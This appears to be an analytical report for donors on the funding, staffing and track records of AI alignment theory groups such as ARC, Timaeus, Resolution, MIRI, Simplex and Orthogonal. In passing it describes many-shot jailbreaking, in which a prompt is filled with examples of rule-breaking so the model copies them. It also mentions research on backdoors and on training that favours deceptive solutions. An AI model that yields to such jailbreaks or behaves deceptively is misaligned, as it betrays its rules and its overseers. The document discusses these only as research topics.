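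ARC received another $1.25 million in 2022 from the FTX Foundation, the charitable arm of a cryptocurrency exchange that went bankrupt that November. ARC wrote in *Funding from FTX* (2022) that the money "morally (if not legally)" belonged to FTX's customers or creditors. The decision to return it was fairly easy because ARC hadn't spent most of the grant and other donors were willing to fill the gap. ARC set the money aside and reported in 2024 that it had returned the grant, less legal and administrative expenses, to the bankruptcy estate. It kept a separate $1.25 million grant from Open Philanthropy.

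American charities file a yearly tax return, usually Form 990, and several websites republish the figures. Grantable lists ARC's totals for 2021, 2023 and 2024, and Intellispect lists them for 2022.

| Year | Income | Spending | What the spending covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $0.48M | $0.15M | Theory |
| 2022 | $4.47M | $1.43M | Theory and evaluations |
| 2023 | $10.04M | $6.27M | Theory and evaluations |
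| 2024 | $5.22M | $9.05M | Theory, perhaps some evaluations, and $4.55M paid to METR |

ARC's 2022 income excludes the FTX money, which ARC evidently recorded as a liability of exactly $1.25 million. Open Philanthropy's two grants made up only about a third of that income, even if both were paid in full that year, so ARC had other substantial donors.

The theory team cost much less than these totals. ARC hired six people for its evaluations project in 2022 and had eight employees at the end of that year. In mid-2023 the theory team had three permanent members, Christiano, Xu and Jacob Hilton, plus up to three temporary ones, according to the Alignment Research Center's *ARC is hiring theoretical researchers*. The 2023 pay list in Lucido Data's *ALIGNMENT RESEARCH CENTER* also includes Elizabeth Barnes and Hjalmar Wijk, who worked on evaluations. Much of the $6.27 million ARC spent that year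 probably went to evaluations.

The 2024 figure is also misleading because half of it was a single grant of $4,553,935, which Kindora identifies as a payment to METR for a "program spin-off". Kindora dates this grant to 2025, but Grantable's totals place it in the 2024 return. This money left with the evaluations team, and subtracting it leaves about $4.5 million. The seven paid people named in the return, including Hilton and four other researchers, earned about $1.3 million between them. The remaining $3.2 million covers everything else, such as other staff, taxes and rent, and may include costs from the evaluations side. The theory team therefore cost at most about $4.5 million in 2024, and possibly a good deal less.

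METR soon outgrew ARC, the organisation it came from. ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research* shows that METR took in $13.6 million in 2024 and spent $8.2 million. Adding that money to ARC's would overstate how much funding the theory work received.

Some of the theory team's work was unpaid. Christiano reported working 60 hours a week for ARC in 2022 and took no pay that year or the next. ARC gave away $262,000 in 2022, nearly a fifth of its spending, and prizes for the contest on eliciting latent knowledge probably account for most of it.

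### A team that stayed small

In January 2024 ARC paused hiring and expected to start again in the second half of the year. Its notice of the pause didn't include a reason. Christiano left for the US AI Safety Institute three months later.

In September 2026 the Alignment Research Center listed five full-time researchers (Christiano, Hilton, Victor Lecomte, Mike Winer and Wilson Wu) and one person in operations. Its 2024 tax return also listed five theory researchers, but only Hilton and Lecomte were on both lists. A team of five that replaces three people loses much of what it knew about which ideas have failed.

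By then ARC had a new source of money. Wu and colleagues acknowledge funding for their 2026 paper on random networks from the Alignment Project, a fund run by the UK AI Security Institute, but don't give the amount. According to OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, which announced the company's own $7.5 million contribution, the whole fund is worth over £27 million and a typical grant is £50,000 to £1 million. The institute received more than 800 applications for the first round, shortlisted 101 and announced 60 grantees. The paper also had less direct support from public research money. Wu was partly supported by a US National Science Foundation fellowship, and Winer acknowledges a grant from the Department of Energy.

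Christiano expected in mid-2026 that the Alignment Research Center would "likely grow rapidly over the next few months". The center planned another round of researcher hiring and was looking for a chief of staff to manage everything except the direction of research. That job matters more than usual because Christiano has many other commitments. He advises the government and sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. According to the foundation, he also serves on its Safety and Security Committee and is an observer on the OpenAI company's board.

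ARC may struggle to expand quickly. Most of its staff first come as visiting researchers, typically for ten weeks, so that both sides can judge the fit. In 2023 ARC expected to invite about half of its visitors to stay. This is a sensible way to hire for an unusual research programme, but each visitor needs a lot of attention from the few researchers who already understand the work.

### From $145,000 to $160 million

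Timaeus grew faster. It began in October 2023 with four people and an initial budget of $145,000. By early 2025, it had eight people, expected to have up to 12 soon, and had about $2.5 million for the year. That comes to between $208,000 and $312,000 a person for all expenses, including computing. At that rate, the initial budget would have paid for less than one person for a year, though Timaeus didn't say how long the money was meant to last.

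In spring 2026, Timaeus described itself as a team of about 20, with hubs in Berkeley, Melbourne and London. Its funders included Coefficient Giving and the UK AI Security Institute. It was hiring three research scientists and an engineer, at salaries of up to $200,000, and was starting a fellowship for senior academics who wanted to contribute without leaving their universities.

Academics contributed from the beginning, including to the first paper on the local learning coefficient. Because universities supplied some of the resources behind Timaeus's papers, its budget understates the total.

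Resolution, which absorbed Timaeus's leaders in June 2026, planned from the start to be much bigger, with 40 to 80 full-time equivalents (FTE) within two years and an initial fundraising target of $100–150 million. In July it announced $160 million from Coefficient Giving, with $108 million as a base and $52 million that depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing power it needs. The grant took six weeks from first conversation to confirmation. Pirate Wires (2026) quotes Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, calling it "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet".

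If Resolution spent its base grant evenly over four years, it would have $27 million a year, about 11 times Timaeus's $2.5 million budget for 2025. The $160 million grant is 64 times that budget, but it covers an unstated number of years. With an average of 60 staff, $27 million a year would be $450,000 a person. Some of the extra money would go on pay, which Resolution sets well above the norm for nonprofits, though it doesn't match the equity that leading AI companies offer. The base grant also includes a small budget for grants to other groups.

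Comparing totals is fairer. ARC spent about $12.4 million over 2021–2024, including what its evaluations team cost before the split but not the payment to METR. Resolution's base grant is nearly nine times that. Six weeks is a short time to assess such a large commitment, but Coefficient Giving already knew the field well and was funding Timaeus. Making part of the money conditional also limits the damage if Resolution can't find enough good people.

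### What the computers are for

ARC has so far needed very little computing power because it mostly does mathematics. According to MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, only a minority of the projects ARC offers to trainees involve "some empirical work" (*Alignment Research Center (ARC)*).

Wu and colleagues' experiments on random networks needed little hardware. Their widest networks have 256 neurons per layer, and running one with four hidden layers takes about 650,000 arithmetic operations. Most of the computation went into finding the correct answer to compare the estimates with, which took about 17 billion runs, or roughly 10¹⁶ operations. A graphics processor (GPU) that sustains ten trillion operations a second would finish that in about 20 minutes.

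ARC's work is cheap now partly because it is still far from its goal. If its plan works, explaining a leading language model would cost about as much as training it, and only an AI company or a government could pay for that.

Timaeus needs bigger machines because it takes its measurements by making random changes to a model's weights. This requires access to the weights, so it uses models that it trains itself or that others have released openly. Timaeus's rule of thumb is that anyone who can train a model can also take these measurements, although this takes more memory than training does. At a minimum, the computer has to store four numbers for each weight: its current value, its original value, the direction in which the loss is changing, and a running average that sets the step size. The small language model that Timaeus studied most has 3 million parameters, so at two bytes per number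 it needs 24 megabytes, which any laptop could handle. A model with 100 billion parameters would need 800 gigabytes, all the memory of ten 80-gigabyte GPUs.

By spring 2026 Timaeus was advertising for an engineer to work at about that scale, far beyond the 2.8 billion parameters of the largest model named in the experiments described so far. Resolution plans to buy GPUs for small and medium-sized experiments but has ruled out large training runs.

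The newest expense is paying for AI models to do research. AI companies usually charge by the token, so the bill depends on how much text a model reads and writes. Theoretical work once needed little equipment, but a theorist may now have several models trying to prove lemmas all day. Resolution expects most of its impact to come from very successful automation, which it says "means lots of tokens". It is prepared to raise at least ten times its original target if it can show that many automated investigations work in parallel.

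### The case for a large organisation

Resolution's founders think it needs to be large mainly because of automation. In June 2026 they said that automated alignment research might now be possible, because coding agents had improved rapidly since late 2025, making automated experiments feasible, and AI models had begun to do new mathematics, such as disproving a conjecture of Paul Erdős about distances between points. But producing a steady supply of reliable research this way would take a lot of engineering, including tools for models to run experiments and ways for a model from one company to check work by a model from another. Resolution doubts that a small nonprofit could build all of this within two or three years.

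Theory is supposed to make automated research safer. Resolution's founders write that "a proof is worth a thousand experiments". An AI that runs thousands of experiments and reports the best result may find something that only looks like progress. Requiring the result to agree with a theory, and the theory to predict the next experiment, gives two ways to catch such mistakes.

The second argument concerns access to AI models. Companies now withhold some of their best models from general release for long periods. They may refuse to share such a model with an outside group that can't protect it from theft, or other parties may have a say in who gets access. Security is expensive whether it serves ten people or eighty, so a large organisation can spread the cost over more research.

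Resolution also expects different theories to be more useful together. One method it studies is debate, in which two AIs argue and a person judges who is right. Game theory might show that honesty is the best strategy, but that result is useless if ordinary training never leads the AIs to that strategy. Predicting what training leads to is the sort of problem singular learning theory addresses. If two separate organisations share ideas every six months and superintelligence arrives within a few years, they will have only a few chances to combine their work.

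These arguments are reasonable, although they come from people who were raising money for a large organisation. The argument about interaction is perhaps the weakest, because ARC and Timaeus have both been small enough for everyone to talk regularly, while people at a company of 80 may not know what other teams are doing. Resolution plans to give a few research directors considerable control over their own teams. This preserves some of the advantages of small groups but may also reduce the interaction that justified the merger.

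The argument about access is stronger, but ARC's experience shows that an organization doesn't have to be large to get access. The counterexample to ARC's stronger conjecture about sampling came from an internal OpenAI model when ARC had about half a dozen staff. Christiano and Hilton both used to work at OpenAI, so other small groups might not get the same opportunity. One collaboration also provides less access than having such a model available every day.

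OpenAI thinks that research needing frontier models and a great deal of computing power is often difficult for independent groups, but that companies have no particular advantage in many other kinds of research, including conceptual and theoretical work. It gave this reason for contributing to a fund whose typical grants are below £1 million. The people who ran the fund, the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team, later helped to start Resolution. They evidently came to believe that small grants were not enough, though they still want smaller groups to grow and plan to argue for them with funders.

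Growth on this scale could also harm those groups. Resolution admits that experienced researchers are scarce and that it may recruit people who would otherwise have founded their own organisations. It doesn't plan to take on people who still need substantial mentoring, so it will hire experienced researchers without training many new ones. It would like to share its automation tools with other nonprofits, but this may conflict with the security that AI companies demand.

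### Automation and the problem of checking

ARC is trying to automate its research while still small. On its hiring page, it "tentatively" accepted expressions of interest from automation engineers, with no timeline for hiring one. When Christiano returned, ARC was actively looking for an automation lead, an engineer who would build better tools, organise how researchers use AI, and secure access to models and computing power. He said that ARC's researchers already used AI extensively and that he wanted to automate the work as quickly as possible.

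The main objection is that AI can produce research faster than people can judge its quality. Resolution takes this objection seriously. *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a 2026 paper by Bowkis and colleagues to which Resolution refers readers, discusses it in detail. In Resolution's summary, language models make mistakes, and some will be very hard to catch when a project depends on judgement about which questions are worth asking. This would be a problem even if every model were aligned. Resolution isn't confident that automation will work in time.

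Timaeus had already run into a version of this. By spring 2026 its AI assistants were doing theoretical calculations, running experiments and writing code. It said the main bottleneck was "no longer execution but verification and supervision". It wanted to hire people who had supervised graduate students, because they were used to judging work they hadn't done themselves.

The time researchers need to check results limits how much automation can help. If checking a result takes a fifth as long as producing it, a researcher could get through only five times as many results, even if AI produced them instantly and for free. Buying more tokens wouldn't raise that limit. Hiring more researchers would, but Resolution expects to be short of good ones.

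Proof-checking software removes part of the burden by confirming that a proof is correct, but it can't confirm that the theorem is the one people needed. For example, an AI could correctly refute Dunbar and Aaronson's conjecture by exploiting the apparent slip in its wording, without teaching anyone anything about neural networks. Resolution similarly suggests that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics.

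ARC is better placed to use AI in its research than it was in 2022, when no program could have scored its researchers' attempts to define a heuristic estimator. Now that ARC is trying to outperform sampling, an AI can test thousands of variations on a method and keep the ones with the smallest errors, though a small error wouldn't show that a method is mechanistic.

Timaeus's research is harder to automate in this way. A program can check whether a network's induction circuit formed earlier, but it takes judgement to decide whether a cluster of tokens means anything or whether a measured quantity matters for safety. If AI makes it easy to produce hundreds of plausible interpretations, researchers may end up with more than they can test.

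Christiano has similar doubts about relying on AI to do the thinking later. He expects that AI's strategic and conceptual work may remain "slop", meaning work that looks good in the short term, even when AI is speeding up everything else. People would then be short of time when they most needed new ideas. He sees this as a reason to work out ARC's approach now, so that AI will have a well-defined project to accelerate. If he is right, paying a few good theorists today might achieve more than spending far more money on tokens in a crisis.

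### Is it still cheap?

ARC and Timaeus got their results up to 2025 at low cost. ARC's theory team had between two and about six researchers for most of that time, and Timaeus had eight people after its first year or so. Both also benefited from work that didn't appear in their budgets, done by an unpaid founder in one case and by university staff in the other.

The work on singular learning theory has moved from a small nonprofit into an organisation with at least $108 million. ARC is still small but is trying to grow, and buying more AI assistance will raise its costs even if it hires nobody. Mathematics itself hasn't become more expensive, since a theorist can still prove a theorem with a pencil, but Resolution is betting that theorists who work that way will be too slow.

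Funders could reasonably treat ARC and Timaeus as long shots, since a few million dollars a year was a small price for a chance at a theory that might make AI safe, but they should expect more from $108 million. If Resolution only produces more results like those Timaeus had by 2026, it will have been a bad investment.

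## How comparable theory groups have fared

Resolution is too new to judge, but other small groups have sought donations for theory that might make AI safe, and some are old enough to have a track record. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in Berkeley, has done technical research since 2013. Simplex, which started in 2024, studies how neural networks represent the world, and its methods are the closest to Timaeus's. Orthogonal, a European group that appeared in 2023, wanted to express a safe goal for a superintelligent AI as a mathematical formula.

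### MIRI and bets on unproved statements

MIRI began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence and for years mainly wrote and spoke about the dangers of advanced AI. In 2013 it changed its name and turned to mathematics. In a 2016 appeal to donors, MIRI described its purpose as technical research to make sure smarter-than-human AI turns out well. In its main agenda, agent foundations, it studied how an ideal reasoner should handle problems that ordinary probability theory leaves out, such as uncertainty about a mathematical fact or reasoning about a program much like itself.

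Its best-known result, logical induction, dates from September 2016. Like ARC's heuristic estimators, it concerns how to assign sensible probabilities to statements nobody has proved. It models the problem as a market in mathematical statements. A share in "the millionth digit of √101 is 5" pays $1 if the statement is true, so a price of 10 cents means a probability of 10%. Every day an algorithm sets a price for each statement, while another program gradually outputs what it has proved. Traders may use any strategy computable in polynomial time. The algorithm is a logical inductor if no such trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount of money.

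Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues at MIRI proved that such an algorithm exists, and this one condition has many consequences. For instance, if no fast strategy predicts the digits better than guessing does, the prices of statements about later and later digits must settle near 10 cents. Otherwise, a trader could keep buying underpriced statements or selling overpriced ones. But the guarantee only covers the long run, so prices can be absurd for a very long time first, and the algorithm is far too slow to use. Six years later, ARC was still looking for an estimator that gives reasonable answers straight away.

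### The expert review of 2016

In 2016 Open Philanthropy was considering a grant to MIRI of about $1.5 million a year. It found the work hard to judge, so it arranged an unusually thorough review. MIRI chose five of its best results from the previous 18 months, four of which were written up. Two of four technical advisers (Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Chris Olah and Dario Amodei) read each paper. Open Philanthropy also commissioned outside reviews from seven computer science professors and a graduate student. Daniel Dewey, one of its programme officers, spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda, and the advisers and grant staff then met for a day.

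Open Philanthropy assessed MIRI's progress separately from how much its agenda would matter if it succeeded. Most reviewers thought the mathematics was nontrivial but unimpressive, though one paper, on software that reasons about its own proofs, impressed its outside reviewer. Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without supervision. MIRI had spent $1.65 million in 2015 alone. The advisers strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. Open Philanthropy still gave MIRI $500,000, partly because it wasn't sure that its own assessment was right.

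The warning about deep learning looks sound a decade later, since deep learning has produced all of the leading AI systems. The verdict on progress held up less well. MIRI had not yet written up the fifth result, logical induction, and had asked Open Philanthropy to keep it confidential, so only Dewey and Christiano reviewed it. Once the result was public, a machine learning researcher with an outstanding reputation wrote a very positive review. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017) gives this review as the main reason for a new grant of $3.75 million over three years. The funder was still sceptical, given the balance of its advisers' opinions, but it now thought MIRI had a real chance of proving extremely valuable. In 2019 it added $2.65 million over two years.

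Funders could usefully copy much of this review's design. A good mathematician can check a proof without an opinion on AI safety, so it makes sense to ask different people about progress and relevance. Open Philanthropy also published the outside reviews of the finished papers, without names, so that other donors could read them. MIRI predicted that the reviewers probably wouldn't be impressed, whether or not it had made substantial progress, because they had too little time to discuss the work with its researchers. If that was right, their lack of enthusiasm was weak evidence that MIRI had made little progress.

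The review had other weaknesses. Open Philanthropy asked MIRI to favour work by newer staff, which helped it judge what another hire might add but not what MIRI's best people could do. Christiano, the most optimistic of the advisers, had previously collaborated with MIRI. After all those reviews, one further expert's opinion was the biggest factor in a grant more than seven times as large. In such a small field, a funder may have to rely on one or two people who understand the work, however carefully it designs the process.

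### Almost four years of private research

By the time of the larger grant, MIRI had shifted much of its effort to a search for new foundations for AI that did not depend on gradient descent, which it had begun early in 2017. It wanted people to be able to see how a system thinks instead of having to work it out afterwards. It kept most of this research private. In December 2019 it reported "steady progress" but disappointing concrete results.

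A year later, MIRI's executive director, Nate Soares, wrote in *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) that the project had "largely failed". Neither he nor Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, had enough hope left to keep it as their main focus. Soares didn't know whether MIRI had carried out the work badly, the problem was too hard or the underlying theory was wrong. He also thought work this slow was worth abandoning even if it might eventually succeed, because advanced AI could arrive first.

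It took MIRI almost four years to give up on the research direction, and even then it couldn't say what had gone wrong. It deserves credit for saying so publicly. MIRI's finances had shown no sign of trouble. In 2020 it expected to spend slightly over $7.4 million, more than four times its 2015 spending, and it received $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy. Because the research was private, outsiders had little chance of noticing the problem earlier.

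The admission covered only the directions from 2017. MIRI's researchers continued to publish on agent foundations, including infra-Bayesianism, a theory of how to reason when the truth may not be among the hypotheses being considered. But in 2024, eleven years after it began technical research, MIRI put policy and public communication ahead of research. It had concluded that technical work was very unlikely to solve alignment in time (MIRI, 2024).

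MIRI set out to make smarter-than-human AI safe. It produced an elegant theorem and several new frameworks, but no method that developers could use. It also did some good that readers of its research plans would not have predicted. In 2016, Open Philanthropy credited it with describing the problem of aligning an AI's values earlier and in more detail than almost anyone else, and with helping other researchers and organisations get started. ARC's record is similar in that its best-known contributions include the problem of eliciting latent knowledge and the organisation that became METR.

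### Simplex and the shape of a belief

Adam Shai, a neuroscientist, and Paul Riechers, a physicist, founded Simplex. Their approach comes from computational mechanics, which Filan (2024) introduces in *Adam Shai and Paul Riechers on Computational Mechanics* as a part of physics that studies how to predict random processes. They wanted to know what a network has to represent to predict well.

Suppose a machine is always in one of three states, A, B or C, which nobody can see. At each step, it has a 90% probability of staying in the same state and a 5% probability of moving to each of the others. It then prints a letter, which matches its state 85% of the time and is each of the other letters 7.5% of the time. An observer who starts with no idea of the state and sees an A should give the three states probabilities of 85%, 7.5% and 7.5%. If the next letter is also A, the probability of state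 A rises to 97%. If the next letter is B instead, the probabilities become 36%, 59% and 5%.

The rule behind these numbers is Bayes's theorem. If b_i is the observer's probability for state i, then after the letter x the new probability for state j is

b′_j = P(x | j) × Σ_i b_i P(i → j) / P(x).

Three probabilities that add up to one can be plotted as a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state. Every possible sequence of letters leads to a point, and for some machines of this kind the points form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales.

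Shai, Riechers and their collaborators first calculated the fractal, then trained a transformer to predict the next letter without giving it the hidden states or the rule. They looked for the fractal in the residual stream, the list of numbers that a transformer keeps for each token and that its layers add to. They called this list a and searched for fixed numbers W and c that brought Wa + c as close as possible to the correct beliefs. When they plotted the resulting values, the fractal appeared, as they report in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*.

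This is better evidence than most of Timaeus's early experiments provided, because the theory specified a detailed picture in advance. Some of the agreement is unsurprising, since a network that predicts these letters perfectly has to use the relevant information somehow, but it didn't have to store the information in such a simple form. Shai (2024), in *Building the science of predictive systems for AI safety*, also reports that the activations contain information about the whole future, beyond the next token. For example, a process might print two random bits and then a third that is 1 only if the first two differ. The next bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 before the first random bit and before the second, but what comes after it is different. A network that stored only information about the next bit could treat the two situations alike.

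In July 2025, Simplex (2025) reported progress in several directions, including how attention produces this geometry. The update rule above processes the letters one by one, whereas an attention layer processes all the earlier letters at once. Simplex and its collaborators found that transformers carry out a constrained version of the rule, and used those constraints to explain patterns that the original theory didn't. Another paper argued that ordinary next-token training is enough to explain why language models learn from examples in their prompts.

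All of these results still depend on data from processes that the researchers designed. A language model's training text has no known list of hidden states, so researchers can't calculate in advance what shape to look for. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (Levinson, 2026), which Simplex supported, examines whether models trained on ordinary text contain similar shapes. This is the most important question for the approach, and work on it was still at an early stage two years after the first result.

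When it began raising money, Simplex aimed to stress-test its approach, create rigorous benchmarks for AI safety and develop a science of what AI systems can do. It has made good progress on the first aim and some on the third, but these papers don't provide a safety benchmark. In an interview with Astera, a science funder, the founders argued that people who don't understand a model's internal geometry are largely blind to its intentions. But a belief about which of three states a machine is in is very different from an intention. Simplex hasn't failed at anything yet and may need more time.

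### Orthogonal's formal goal

Tamsin Leake announced Orthogonal in 2023 and expected "significant progress on ambitious alignment" within "months to years". *Orthogonal's Formal-Goal Alignment theory of change* (carado, 2023), which Leake posted under a username that May, describes the plan. Orthogonal would write, entirely in mathematics, a goal that leads to good outcomes when an AI pursues it, and would design an AI that pursues whatever formal goal it receives. It chose mathematics because an AI's concepts may change as it learns, so a goal that depends on human concepts could come to mean something else.

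The proposed goal was the question-answer counterfactual interval, or QACI. Roughly, a person receives a computer file containing an arbitrary question, has some time to think, and saves an answer. This happens once in reality. The goal is defined by what the person would have written if the file had contained a different question, such as a request for a good way to score the AI's possible actions. The AI has to guess that hypothetical answer and choose the action that scores best.

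For this to be mathematics, the formula has to define where in the universe the file is. Leake and Persson, in *formalizing the QACI alignment formal goal*, do this by considering every possible universe and every program that could read the file out of it, and giving more weight to simpler ones. They did substantial work to build the whole expression from basic set theory, but several of its parts are only assumed. One is a function for marking genuine answers, which must be too hard for a superintelligent AI to compute by any trick but easy enough for people to compute. Another is the AI itself, which appears only as a program that makes good guesses about what scores well, although Orthogonal was supposed to design that program.

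The preference for simple explanations was also a problem, because a simple possible universe might contain beings who plant a copy of the file to dictate the answer. Leake and Persson tried to guard against this, but a later post apparently by Leake, *Epistemic states as a potential benign prior*, was still looking for a way to weigh hypotheses that such beings couldn't exploit. One reader of Orthogonal's plan suggested trying it on easier problems first, such as getting an AI to make as many diamonds as possible. That would have been a good way to find out sooner whether the approach worked.

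Orthogonal seems to have gone quiet. *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety* (2023) put its staff at about three. *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2024* (2024) still listed its QACI agenda among those with public results, but QACI isn't one of the nine theoretical agendas in a later edition, Shallow Review's *Theory*. In March 2026, Leake's profile still listed head of research at Orthogonal as a current job, and the group's donation page still carried the launch announcement. Leake's list of posts contained no announcement that the project had ended or failed. The public record may be incomplete, because Leake has hidden some posts out of concern that careless readers would spread dangerous ideas.

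Three years after the launch, Orthogonal had partly formalised the first half of its plan. It is unclear whether the group thinks the direction has failed. It had expected the plan to save the world in fewer than half of possible futures, and perhaps in fewer than a tenth.

Donors at the time had trouble telling these groups apart. In late 2023, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) listed $713,000 for Orthogonal and $455,400 for Timaeus, including money from a parallel programme, Lightspeed Grants. It also listed $75,500 for "Shai Interpretability Research", probably Adam Shai's work before Simplex existed. The grant process favours projects that at least one adviser is excited about, so these amounts don't reflect a consensus. Still, Orthogonal was due to receive over nine times as much as Shai Interpretability Research, which seems to have led to the clearest result.

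### What three cases say about the odds

None of the three groups has made an AI system in use any safer. If every such group had the same independent chance p of doing so, the probability of three failures would be (1 − p)³. That is 73% if p is 10%, and 34% if p is 30%. It falls below 5% only when p is above 63%. Three failures therefore rule out a very high p, but they are consistent with both a low and a moderate one. Simplex has also had too little time for its lack of success to count as a full failure.

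The cases are not a random sample either. All three groups left enough documents to study, and a group that ran out of money after six months might have left nothing. The cases also aren't fully independent, since Orthogonal largely shared MIRI's view of the risks, and one of the people who announced Timaeus co-wrote the first Simplex paper. MIRI's failure is a poor guide to ARC and Timaeus in one important way, because its 2017 project tried to avoid the methods behind modern AI, while ARC and Timaeus study networks that those methods produce.

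The cases are more informative about how long a group can continue without finding out whether it is right. Simplex could test its first prediction as soon as it had trained a small transformer. MIRI's private project had no comparable test that outsiders could see, and Orthogonal's formula needed an AI that nobody knew how to build. ARC's deadline of 6–12 months is unusually short by comparison. Timaeus is at more risk of repeating MIRI's experience because its measurements can succeed without helping alignment. Before funding a theory group, a donor could reasonably ask which result within the next year would persuade its researchers to stop.

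## How outsiders and insiders judge the progress

Most donors can't follow a proof about cumulants or check a susceptibility calculation, so they look for signs that other people value the work. They can count some of these signs, such as peer-reviewed papers and cases where outsiders have used the work. For the rest, they rely on the opinions of reviewers, funders and other researchers, who often know the people they are judging.

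### Papers, users and laboratories

Both groups have published peer-reviewed papers. ARC's theorems on backdoors appeared at a theoretical computer science conference in 2025. According to Timaeus's *Final update and close-out (August 2026)*, *Patterning* appeared at ICML 2026, a leading machine learning conference. In that paper, Wang and Murfet changed what small networks learn by changing their training data. Jesse Hoogland and Daniel Murfet also helped write *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a journal survey with authors from Harvard, MIT, METR and many other places. Researchers who study the insides of networks by other methods evidently regard Timaeus's leaders as colleagues.

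A citation is most informative to a donor when it comes from someone outside the group who needed the result. ARC's best example is the work of Dunbar and Aaronson at the University of Texas, who proved a theorem in order to apply ARC's no-coincidence conjecture to neural networks. Outsiders have also worked for years on ARC's problem of eliciting latent knowledge. It is harder to say who counts as an outsider for Timaeus, because academics have written papers with its staff from the beginning. The number of models Timaeus has uploaded doesn't show how much other people have used them, which is what a donor would want to know.

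The best-documented connection between either group and a frontier AI company is that OpenAI's technology found the counterexample to ARC's stronger conjecture about sampling. This isn't evidence that ARC's research has helped OpenAI build or test a model.

Timaeus's final report to its donors is fairly candid about what became of its plans. It dropped a project on many-shot jailbreaking, in which a user fills a prompt with examples of a model breaking its rules to get the model to do the same, and studied related questions elsewhere. Its planned work on whether training favours simple, deceptive solutions led to a position paper, *You Are What You Eat*. Timaeus describes *Patterning* as the applied continuation and says it targets biases in reward models, the models that score answers during reinforcement learning. Correcting such a bias would be much closer to practical use than the experiments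 with brackets and induction circuits that Wang and Murfet reported in January.

### The verdict of Resolution's founders

Four of the seven founders of Resolution came from Timaeus, so they were also judging their own work when the founders acknowledged that no theory nonprofit has yet affected deep learning at frontier scale. The founders considered the obstacles to having such an effect in the next two or three years immense.

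Their announcement also praises Timaeus as one of the few groups to connect pure theory to practical applications at billion-parameter scale. The two statements are compatible, because researchers can measure a model of that size without changing how anyone trains one. But the praise is generous, because although Timaeus had taken measurements at that scale, most independent checks of them had used far smaller models.

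The verdict helped their case for a larger organisation, but they could easily have named a counterexample if they had one. They hope that a better understanding of deep learning can soon improve post-training, the stage at which developers shape a model's behaviour after it has learned to predict text. If a company changed its post-training because of singular learning theory and got a better-behaved model, that would be the sort of success they say nobody has had, and it would probably change their minds.

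People other than theorists have this difficulty too. Anthropic's alignment researchers report that they often meet people who want to reduce catastrophic risk but struggle to find work that developers will use to make future systems safe. Resolution would count some failures as useful. It says it wants to stay independent partly because "we might need to yell" if it finds only obstacles to alignment.

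That independence appealed to Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. In *Import AI 461*, he welcomed the new organisation because people will need better alignment techniques before they let AI systems build their successors, and because an independent group could raise the alarm about companies like his own. He endorsed the need for such an organisation but didn't assess there whether Timaeus's theory works.

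### Reviewers with little time

Shallow Review, a recurring survey of technical AI safety, covers ARC's agenda in an entry called *Heuristic explanations*. The entry estimates that one to ten people work on the agenda and lists four outputs: two posts by Eric Neyman of ARC, the paper by Dunbar and Aaronson, and David Matolcsi's critique. The section for critiques is empty, so a reader skimming the entry could mistake Matolcsi's critique, the most detailed case against the agenda, for one of the agenda's achievements.

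The entry is also somewhat wrong about the agenda. It describes the methods that success would produce as "human-legible and worst-case certified", but ARC doesn't expect people to be able to read its explanations, and its estimates would always be open to correction. People who survey the whole field made these mistakes, so a donor who has only a few hours for research will probably make them too.

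The larger table in Shallow Review compares agendas by their papers, staff, funders and the problems they address, but has no column for whether the work is succeeding. By these measures ARC looks reasonably productive. The entry for research on safeguards that people can't easily strip out of open-weight models lists five papers and an estimated 10 to 100 people. But a research programme that made no progress could still add papers to its entry every year.

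Zvi Mowshowitz (2025), a blogger who has advised the Survival and Flourishing Fund on its grants three times, puts both groups in the "high confidence" category of *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*. This means he is confident that they are at least good choices for a donation. He calls ARC a "safe bet" with a long record of good work, and says that Christiano was still excited about it in 2024. He calls Timaeus "a slam dunk" for anyone who wants to fund interpretability, and ranks it above Simplex.

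Mowshowitz admits that these ratings rest little on reading the research, because he was very short of time and is "not so great at evaluating papers directly". For Timaeus he relied on its advisers and on praise from the alignment researchers Evan Hubinger, John Wentworth and Vanessa Kosoy. Hubinger is also one of the advisers, so the two sources overlap. Mowshowitz also mentions evidence that Timaeus has influenced research agendas at top AI companies, but he doesn't describe it. If he is right, Timaeus has changed what some of their researchers study, which is a smaller effect than changing how the companies train models.

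Mowshowitz discloses conflicts of interest for several other groups but none for ARC or Timaeus. But his guide has no bad reviews, because he leaves out groups he considers poor choices without mentioning them. Orthogonal got "high confidence" too, although he noted that his sources were less enthusiastic about it than before, because he thought its long-shot approach was still worth trying. A group with a weak record can therefore keep the top rating if its idea seems important enough, and new results might affect his opinion of ARC or Timaeus less than a change of opinion among the people he trusts.

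*My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* describes a two-week visit by someone with more relevant training, in statistical physics, who worked on some of ARC's problems. The visitor found the daily work "astonishingly concrete" and thought the agenda had a clear story about aligning even superintelligent AI. This was a real change of opinion, because in 2022 the visitor couldn't see how to turn ARC's ideas into experiments. However, the visitor came at the invitation of ARC's Mike Winer, and the account ends by encouraging readers to apply for a job there.

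### What funders said they were paying for

A grant is some evidence that a funder with advisers found a project promising, but the published reasons are often so brief that they show only what the funder hoped for. Open Philanthropy said it made its November 2022 grant to ARC because ARC focused on techniques that developers could adopt in existing systems and that would scale to future ones. Four years later, the most obvious gap in ARC's record is the lack of such adoption. Good Ventures' *Timaeus* (2025) gives an equally hopeful reason for two grants made that January. It says that singular learning theory might explain how training data and a network's design determine its behaviour in new situations, which "could lead to valuable applications".

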